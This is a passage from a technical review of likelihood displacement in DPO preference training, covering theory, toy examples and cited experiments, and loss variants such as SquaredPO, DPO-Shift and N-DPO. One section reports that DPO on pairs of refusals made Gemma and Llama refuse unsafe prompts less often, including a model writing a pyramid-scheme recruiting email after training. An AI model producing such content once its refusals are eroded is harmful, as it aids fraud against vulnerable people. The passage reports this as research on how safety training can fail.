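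A randomly chosen training pair had a higher score than a randomly chosen unused pair about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a clear difference after so little training, although it comes from only three runs, each tested on at most 100 training pairs. It shows that the model responds differently to pairs it was trained on, but not that it can reproduce them.

The researchers then added pairs whose chosen response withholds an invented private identifier and whose rejected response reveals it. The figure fell to about 60–63%, though not for every type of pair. The identifiers also became much less likely under the model. But the model trained without these pairs had never seen the identifiers, so it had nothing to forget. A better explanation for the drop is that DPO normally makes the text of rejected responses less likely.

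## Why can the chosen response become less likely?

Likelihood displacement occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the preference loss also falls. Several groups had reported it before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The earlier worked example, where the chosen response's log-probability fell by 2, is a small case of it.

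The probability that the chosen response loses goes to other responses, and the harm depends on which ones. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as ones with the same meaning, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

### Is the fall inevitable?

One argument, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises, holds that DPO must make chosen responses less likely. It rests on the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model, which is a KL divergence with a minus sign:

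$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model. If developers have just run SFT on the chosen responses, the reference model imitates those responses, so they resemble its samples and their average log-probability should fall too. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found larger falls after longer SFT.

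But a chosen response is usually the better of two, so it isn't a typical sample from the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third response has the highest reward. The best policy's log-ratios average −0.33 over the reference model's samples. If we sample pairs of different responses and always choose the one with the higher reward, they average +0.49 over the chosen responses. The rejected responses account for the overall fall. So the argument explains why SFT on the chosen responses makes displacement more likely, but it doesn't show that DPO always causes it.

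### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on small models, on interference between many training examples, or on the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these. Their prompts gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked if the model would say it. After a short round of SFT, they trained the model in each run for 100 DPO steps on a single prompt, with one-token responses such as "Yes" and "No". They did ten runs for each combination of model and pair of responses, and excluded any run in which the loss ever rose.

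| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token | Tokens that gained | Chosen token's net change after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | +0.18 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No", but also "Yes", " Yes", " yes" | – |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No", but also "yes", "Yeah" | +0.84 |
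| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" | +0.86 |

Much of this displacement is benign because the probability moves to another form of the same word, such as "yes" with a capital letter or a leading space, which models treat as a separate token. It is not benign when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings. For example, when the researchers trained OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps.

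That shift was temporary. By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90, so the model was again giving a negative answer. The table also shows the largest fall between any two steps, so the falls can look more lasting than they were. In four of the six cases, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than before training. The paper lists only the three tokens that gained most in each run, and a dash means that the chosen token was not regularly among them. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can push probability towards an opposite answer, but weaker evidence that the shift lasts.

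The results were similar for some models without the SFT stage, and for IPO. With IPO, OLMo's probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 and its probability of "Yes" rose 0.50 by step 25, so IPO's finite target for the margin does not prevent displacement.

### How "Yes" gains when "No" beats "Never"

A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token $z$ has a vector of its own, $W_z$, known as its unembedding. The token's score is the dot product of the two, and the model turns scores into probabilities:

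$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{W_z \cdot h}}{\sum_{z'} e^{W_{z'} \cdot h}}$$

For one-token responses, the sum cancels when we subtract the rejected log-probability from the chosen one:

$$\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l) = (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) \cdot h$$

Moving $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ increases this difference fastest. That direction depends only on how the two tokens differ, and moving along it can raise a third token's logit more than either of theirs.

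Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. Each has the vector shown below and a fixed offset added to its score, and these offsets set the starting probabilities. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is $(1, 0)$. A step of length 1 in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| Token | Vector | Start | After one step | After two steps |
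|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 after the first step and to 0.598 after the second. Over the two steps, the chosen response, "No", goes from 8 times to 59 times as likely as the rejected response, "Never". Training has widened the gap between them as intended, but the model now answers "Yes" 87% of the time.

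Both negative words lie on the left, with "Never" further out, so a step away from "Never" goes right, past "No" and towards "Yes". A token gains probability if its vector lies further along the step than the probability-weighted average vector. At the start, that average is −0.9 in the first coordinate and "No" is at −1, so "No" becomes less likely.

If "No" is instead the chosen response and "Yes" the rejected one, a step of the same length goes left. The probabilities become 0.74 for "No", 0.25 for "Never" and 0.01 for "Yes". "No" still loses a little probability, but it goes to "Never", which has a similar meaning, much as the real models shifted from "Yes" to " yes".

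Training also changes the token vectors, which the toy model holds fixed. It moves the chosen token's vector towards $h$ and the rejected token's vector away from $h$, which always makes the chosen token more likely. Displacement occurs when moving $h$ lowers the chosen token's probability by more than these vector changes raise it.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this account. They assume that training can adjust every hidden state freely and takes very small steps. For a single pair with one-token responses, the chosen token's probability is more likely to fall when its vector is similar to the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens have vectors that align with the difference between those two vectors. That alignment also determines which other tokens gain the most probability.

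They then checked the vectors of the real models. In all six combinations in the table, the larger part of the difference vector was at right angles to the chosen token's vector. For Gemma's "No" and "Never", that part had a length of 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along "No". Training on that pair therefore moves the hidden state mostly in directions unrelated to "No".

Other pairs in the dataset can make the chosen response even less likely. This happens if they reject the same token, but it can also happen if they involve entirely different tokens, because training on them shifts probability towards their own chosen responses on every similar prompt.

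### Scoring pairs by similarity

For longer responses, the model has a different hidden state at each position, and the theory adds a term for how similar the chosen response's hidden states are to the rejected response's. The coefficients in that term can have either sign, but in the models and datasets tested more than 69% were positive on average. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

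$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H(y_w) \cdot H(y_l) - \|H(y_w)\|^2, \qquad H(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the response. If $H(y_w) = (3,1)$ and $H(y_l) = (1,3)$, the score is $6 - 10 = -4$. If $H(y_l)$ is instead $(6,2)$, which points in the same direction as $H(y_w)$ and has twice its length, the score is $20 - 10 = 10$. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

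To test this, Razin and colleagues scored pairs from UltraFeedback with three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each set for one epoch. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the change in the chosen responses' likelihood, which fell sharply in the highest-scoring sets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. They report similar findings on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

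Earlier work had suggested that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, could help predict displacement. When the researchers ranked pairs by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every set, and the few decreases were small. Ranking pairs by comparing only the last hidden state of each response gave the same result. Two responses can therefore cause displacement even when they share few words, because the model represents them similarly.

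The score also depends heavily on length. Most hidden states in current models point in similar directions, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. One high-scoring pair consisted of two tutorials on fishtail braids, with 268 tokens in the chosen one and 564 in the rejected one. A low-scoring pair had a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the chosen response and a 16-token non-answer as the rejected one. The researchers did not try ranking pairs by length alone, so it's unclear how much of the score's success comes from similarity and how much from length.

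### Training on refusals and getting compliance

The most worrying case in the paper comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct on 85% of a set of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse. The models already refused most such requests, and the training was meant to make them refuse more.

The pairs were on-policy, meaning each model wrote its own two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. Since the models usually refused, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

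One epoch of DPO made both models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the test prompts. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 59 for Gemma and 48 for Llama. When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama originally gave two short refusals that differed only in wording, but after training it wrote the email.

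When the chosen and rejected responses are both refusals, the pair resembles one that prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between the two responses has little to do with refusing, so training the model away from the rejected one can make refusals in general less likely. This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that the theory does not predict which outputs become more likely when responses are long.

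Refusal rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, which fits this explanation less well. The chosen responses in those pairs were compliant, so a fall in their probability does not explain the drop in refusals. Something else must have caused it, perhaps a general shift towards the style of the chosen answers.

The learning rate was also high. For each dataset, the researchers used the highest rate they tried that still lowered the loss, which here was 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments. The result shows that DPO on refusals can undo refusal, but it doesn't show how often this happens at lower learning rates.

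### What prevented it

The researchers compared three remedies. The first was to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The second was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after dividing out the effect of length. The third was to replace the pairs with human-labelled responses from many different models, always matching a refusal with a non-refusal.

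| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. Their probability presumably went to other refusals, so the drop was harmless in this case. A model can therefore behave well even when the chosen responses become less likely.

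Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, while pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high ones. A developer could see this difference without the scores, so in safety training, dropping the pairs with two similar outcomes might work nearly as well as using the scores. The score should be more useful where outcomes are harder to label.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The filtered run kept 5% of the training set, or about 18 pairs. That is less than one batch of 32, so by the stated settings it made about one update, while the full run made about 12. Less training could explain a smaller fall in refusals, though not a rise. Results were similar when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, and refusal rates dropped when they kept more, but they don't report results for a random subset of the same size. The run on human-labelled pairs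 used one-fifth the learning rate of the others. All the prompts were unsafe, so the tests couldn't measure whether the remedies also increased over-refusal.

Filtering also discards most of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their method tries small random changes to the model and follows those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

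### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace displacement to a different cause, the downward push on responses that are already unlikely. They start from a formula for how one training step on an input $x_u$ changes the model's predictions for another input $x_o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the change in token scores that would reduce the loss on the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change on $x_u$ carries over to $x_o$, which depends on how similarly the model processes them. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

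For SFT, $\mathcal{G}$ is the model's predicted distribution minus the one-hot vector for the correct token. DPO has two such terms with opposite signs, one for each response, and scales both by $\beta$ and the gradient weight. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, and the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning.

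The push on the rejected response lowers that token's score and raises every token's score in proportion to its own probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most. Suppose four tokens have the probabilities below and D is the rejected one. A push of size 1 against D gives the third column:

| Token | Before | Pushing D down | Pushing C up and D down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
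| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| C (chosen) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

D's probability was only 0.01, but B and C together lose much more than that, and A gains everything the other three lose. This is called the squeezing effect. If A were the rejected token, the same push would lower its probability from 0.70 to 0.60, and the other three would gain. The effect is therefore strongest when the rejected response is unlikely, which is common in off-policy data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar diagnosis for models that handle images. In these models, the shrinking gradient weight often fails to suppress the push on a rejected response that is already easy to tell apart from the chosen one.

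To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, and tracked the log-probabilities of many responses that were not in the data. During DPO, the chosen response, the rejected response and rewordings of both all became less likely. Rewordings of the chosen response fell more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, so the model still learned the preference.

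To find where the missing probability went, they then recorded the model's most likely token at every position, given the text of the chosen response up to that point. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90. DPO was making the model more certain of whatever it already favoured, which may explain why overtrained models repeat themselves.

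To address this, the researchers run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with the standard procedure, with a win rate of 47% against it. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After two epochs, it won 65% with ChatGPT and 52% with Claude, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

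Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot explain displacement in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland proved that squeezing occurs. That proof covers one-token responses with a fixed hidden state, and considers only the push against the rejected token. The last column of the table adds the push towards the chosen token. The changes proportional to each token's probability then cancel, and the chosen token's probability rises to 0.21. Razin and colleagues prove that it can never fall in this setting.

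However, the two pushes cancel exactly only when the model predicts both tokens from the same preceding text, which is no longer the case once two longer responses diverge. Squeezing could still contribute after that point, and the tracked log-probabilities suggest that it does. Ren and Sutherland note that the effect becomes more complicated in real models.

### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages of decline. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses, and the lost probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. They derive this from the ratio of the loss's gradients with respect to the two probabilities:

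$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_l)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

If the chosen response is 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient for the rejected response is 1,000 times as large. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise argues that the rejected response comes to dominate the loss.

This imbalance arises largely because the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to the two log-probabilities, they are always equal and opposite, as the earlier formula for a training step showed. Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients are balanced, but they calculate those gradients with respect to rewards, and DPO's gradients with respect to implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. The ratio is correct, but it doesn't by itself explain why the chosen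 response becomes less likely. To explain that, they add that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one.

In experiments on a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely as two responses outside the dataset gained probability. The drop was smallest when both responses in each pair started out fairly likely, as in on-policy data.

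They then trained Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model, on mathematics problems. The on-policy responses were the best and worst of eight attempts. The off-policy ones were the dataset's own solutions and answers from a weaker model. GPT-4 graded the results, and the table gives the share of answers with full marks:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
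|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model got worse whenever the rejected response was off-policy, as the squeezing effect would suggest. The larger model did not, and its second-best result came from fully off-policy pairs. On-policy pairs worked best for both models, and the rejected responses' probability fell most slowly with these pairs.

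### Where the explanations agree and differ

All three groups attribute the drop to the push against the rejected response, which can also affect many other responses. They differ on which pairs are risky and which responses gain probability. Under the squeezing account, the risk comes from an unlikely rejected response, and the probability moves to whatever output was already most likely. Yan and colleagues also point to unlikely rejected responses, but expect the probability to spread across other responses. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, the risk comes from a rejected response that the model represents much like the chosen one, and which responses gain depends on the direction in which the two representations differ. In the toy model, squeezing alone would have raised the probability of "No", the most likely token, instead of "Yes".

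Ren and Sutherland write that their conclusions align well with those of Razin and colleagues, but Razin and colleagues consider squeezing an incomplete explanation. The two mechanisms can operate together. On-policy sampling avoids very unlikely rejected responses, which should reduce squeezing, but a model's two samples are often nearly the same answer. The refusal experiment used only on-policy pairs and still produced catastrophic displacement. On-policy data are therefore not enough to prevent displacement when a model gives the same kind of answer almost every time.

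### When displacement does no harm

Even RLHF can lower the chosen response's probability. In the example with three responses, the second response beats the first, so it would be the chosen one in that pair. Its probability still falls from 0.30 to 0.29 under the best policy, because the third response is better than both.

Developers have also used DPO successfully for general chat, where Razin and colleagues think displacement is probably often benign. Most requests have many acceptable answers, so a model can become less likely to produce one wording and still answer well. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, so when a correct solution loses probability, almost all of it goes to wrong ones. The researchers suggest this is why several earlier studies found lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests after DPO.

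## Which changes to the loss keep the chosen response likely?

The DPO loss can be the same whether the chosen response became more likely or the rejected one just lost more probability. The same is true of several variants. Others directly reward a higher probability for the chosen response, or reduce the pressure to make the rejected one less likely. But keeping the chosen response likely is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to give better answers.

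### The family in one notation

Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Their difference is $h$, as in the IPO loss, and equals the growth in the log-probability gap since the start of training:

$$h = r_w - r_l = \text{gap}_\theta - \text{gap}_{\text{ref}}$$

The table compares nine losses on the pair from the earlier worked example, whose log-probabilities under the reference model were −40 (chosen) and −38 (rejected). In the first case, both log-probabilities fall, to −42 and −50. In the second, the chosen one rises to −30 and the rejected one stays at −38. In both cases $h$ is 10. Each response has 20 tokens, so the geometric mean of its token probabilities is $p = \pi_\theta(y)^{1/20}$.

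| Loss | Formula for one pair | Both fall | Only chosen rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| IPO | $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | 25 | 25 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$ | 0 | 0 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\log p_w-\log p_l)-\gamma\big)$ | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| ORPO | $-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$ | 2.15 | 1.55 |
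| Contrastive Preference Optimisation | $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\text{gap}_\theta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | 42.4 | 30.4 |
| DPO with an SFT term | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | 0.733 | 0.613 |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta h-\beta\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big)$ | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(h)+\left(r_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(r_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | 98 | 50 |

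(These figures use $\beta = 0.1$, or 2 for SimPO, with $\tau = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. $\lambda$ is 0.1 for ORPO and 5 for DPO-Positive.)

The first four losses have equal values in the two columns. DPO, IPO and SLiC depend only on $h$, so they push the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal strength. They differ only in how that strength changes as $h$ grows. SLiC (2023) uses a hinge, which stops pushing once $h$ reaches $1/\beta$. The table gives the version of SLiC in *BPO* (2024). The original, SLiC-HF, had no reference model and added an SFT term on a good response, as Liu and colleagues explain.

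The last six methods in the table date from 2024. SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory, and compares average log-probabilities per token. Its loss falls below $\ln 2$ only when the chosen response's average exceeds the rejected response's by more than $\gamma/\beta$. Contrastive Preference Optimisation also drops the reference model, which amounts to assuming that the reference gives every response the same probability, and adds an SFT term. ORPO combines the SFT loss with a comparison of the two responses' odds, so developers can do SFT and preference tuning in one stage.

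DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the example, the chosen log-probability falls by 2, so with $\lambda = 5$ the penalty is 10, which cancels the growth of 10 in the gap. Cal-DPO instead sets a separate target for each log-ratio, positive for the chosen response and negative for the rejected one.

### Weakening the push against the rejected response

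Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_w - f\, r_l)\big)$$

The effect is clearest when the chosen and rejected responses are identical, as in one UltraFeedback pair where both are "Female." DPO's increase for the chosen response and decrease for the rejected one then cancel, while DPO-Shift still makes the response more likely.

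The researchers prove that one step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than one step of DPO when the gradients of the two log-probabilities point in broadly the same direction. For an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, this was true of 71% of the UltraFeedback pairs they tested. However, DPO-Shift usually produces a smaller margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Setting $f$ above 1 has the opposite effects, and with $f = 1.05$ the model soon produced unreadable text.

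Even a small reduction made held-out chosen responses much more likely than they were under DPO. With $f = 0.95$, their perplexity was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. (Perplexity is the inverse of the average token probability, so lower means more likely.) MT-Bench scores did not improve at this setting. Llama 3 8B scored 6.44, slightly below its 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both methods.

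Other settings did better, with Llama reaching 6.74 at $f = 0.9$. But Yang and colleagues compared 16 settings, fixed or changing during training, with one DPO run per model. Seven settings beat DPO with Llama and three did with Qwen, which is weak evidence that DPO-Shift gives better answers. DPO-Shift also did well in a separate head-to-head test, but the judge had the dataset's own answer and instructions to reward closeness to it. The method adds one setting to tune and almost no computation.

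Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that the push should weaken only when the rejected response is already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, replaces the fixed $f$ with

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(p_l - 0.1)\big)$$

If the rejected response's average token probability is 0.2, $g$ is 0.99 and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. At 0.02, $g$ is only 0.02. They compared the methods on Pythia-410M, a small model, after several epochs on HH-RLHF:

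| Method | Change in chosen log-probability | Change for unrelated responses | Growth in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

The two methods with the largest gaps damaged other responses the most. DPO-Shift helped far less than in its own paper, perhaps because of the model, the longer training or the choice of $f$. IPO's finite target limited the fall in the chosen response's likelihood but didn't reverse it. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, SFT on both responses before DPO, didn't prevent the fall (−12.2), although it had raised win rates in their tests.

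Mouiche and Bahi also report that judges consistently preferred the gated models' answers. Gating needs no extra model, but the best threshold varies between models and datasets. When they combined gating with the longer SFT stage and a lower threshold, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M and the chosen responses still became less likely.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the RLHF objective and change its penalty. Let $t = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. An f-divergence is the average of some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses, and the KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t\log t$. Repeating DPO's derivation with another function gives

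$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

For the KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$. The ones cancel, leaving DPO.

Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, but a later proof shows that this is unnecessary. If $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

A second condition, needed to avoid forced displacement, is that $f$ has its minimum at 1 or above. Because the loss involves only responses in the dataset, it can also be derived from a weaker objective that penalises changes only to those responses. Suppose some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, which is likely with only two responses per prompt. The best policy under the weaker objective then keeps every response in the dataset at or below $c$ times its original probability, where $c \le 1$ is the value of $t$ that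 minimises $f$. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, so these responses lose at least 63% of their probability.

SquaredPO, the loss they propose, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, whose minimum is at exactly 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\log t_w - \frac{\beta}{t_l}\log t_l\right)$$

One change to DPO gives each response its own $\beta$, which doubles when the response's probability halves. If the chosen response becomes less likely, its rising $\beta$ strengthens the pull back towards the reference model.

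Pipano and colleagues prove that the second condition is necessary to rule out this kind of displacement, but not that it is sufficient. If the minimum is at exactly 1, their result allows the responses to keep their probability under the weaker objective, but not to gain any. The loss also does little to raise the chosen response's probability far, since $(\log t)/t$ peaks when the response is 2.7 times as likely as before.

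They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the starting model's:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% continued to lose probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

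SquaredPO prevented the decline in the chosen response's likelihood, but it hardly improved on the starting model. One likely reason is that its loss shrinks so early. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the experiments, when the rejected response has become about 150 times less likely and the chosen one hasn't changed, SquaredPO's margin is already 7.4, while DPO's would be 0.05. The experiments used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help SquaredPO. After one epoch, it scored almost the same as DPO on general chat tests. It adds no new setting and needs no extra model.

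### A few tokens cause much of the fall

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examines which tokens lose probability. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response had typically dropped by about 10. The paper's figures imply that about two-thirds of the net fall in log-probability came from 4.9% of tokens in Mistral 7B and 1.8% in OLMo 7B.

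Many of these outliers were full stops, line breaks, common words like "the" and fragments of words. This helps explain how a model can improve while its chosen responses become much less likely. A single improbable line break can make the whole response improbable, even if the model would write nearly the same thing with different formatting.

To limit displacement, they add a penalty for changing the two responses' combined probability:

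$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p_w + p_l}{p_w^{\text{ref}} + p_l^{\text{ref}}}\right)^2$$

If $p_w$ and $p_l$ go from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3, the total stays at 0.9 and there is no penalty. If they fall to 0.4 and 0.2, the total drops to 0.6 and the penalty is $0.16\lambda$. Because $p$ is an average per token, the penalty doesn't hold the total probability of the full responses constant. If the average token probability drops from 0.50 to 0.49, a 200-token response becomes about 57 times less likely, with hardly any penalty.

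N-DPO combines this penalty with a length-normalised DPO loss. The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch, choosing settings by results on an earlier version of AlpacaEval. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning tests in brackets:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
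| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |
| SimPO | 26.3% (−3.3) | 26.7% (+1.1) | 5.2% (−0.7) |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures with all three models, but it kept the chosen responses about as likely as before only in the Llama run. For the other two models, the average log-probability per token fell further under N-DPO than under DPO, from −0.30 to −0.48 for Mistral and from −0.16 to −0.38 for OLMo. The selected N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times as high as the DPO runs, which may explain the larger falls. Both models still gave better answers, without the likelihood gain that the penalty was meant to produce.

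By contrast, DPO-Positive, which directly protects the likelihood of the chosen response, slightly improved the knowledge and reasoning scores, but its win rates were no better than before training. Adding an SFT term, which had prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, lowered chat quality relative to DPO in all three models.

These comparisons are less reliable than the others in the table. Im and colleagues list the settings they searched for DPO, SimPO and the normalised versions, but not for DPO-Positive or the SFT term. They also report two different scores for Llama with the SFT term on the earlier AlpacaEval, 76.4% and 93.5%, so its drop to 4.1% may not be a real effect of the method.

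It's also unclear how much the penalty contributes. In a separate test on Llama, length normalisation alone gave a win rate of 28.5% and adding the penalty raised it to 29.4%, compared with 21.7% for DPO. The full method's win rate was lower in the main results, at 25.0%. The penalty needs one extra setting but no additional model.

### Changing the optimiser

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes how the optimiser minimises the DPO loss. In sharpness-aware minimisation, each step first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The optimiser then calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss.

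Ordinary sharpness-aware training nearly doubles the time per step. The Logits-SAM variant makes the trial move only in the output layer, which holds 1.8% of Mistral 7B's trainable weights. It made training Pythia-2.8B only 2–3% slower and used almost no extra memory.

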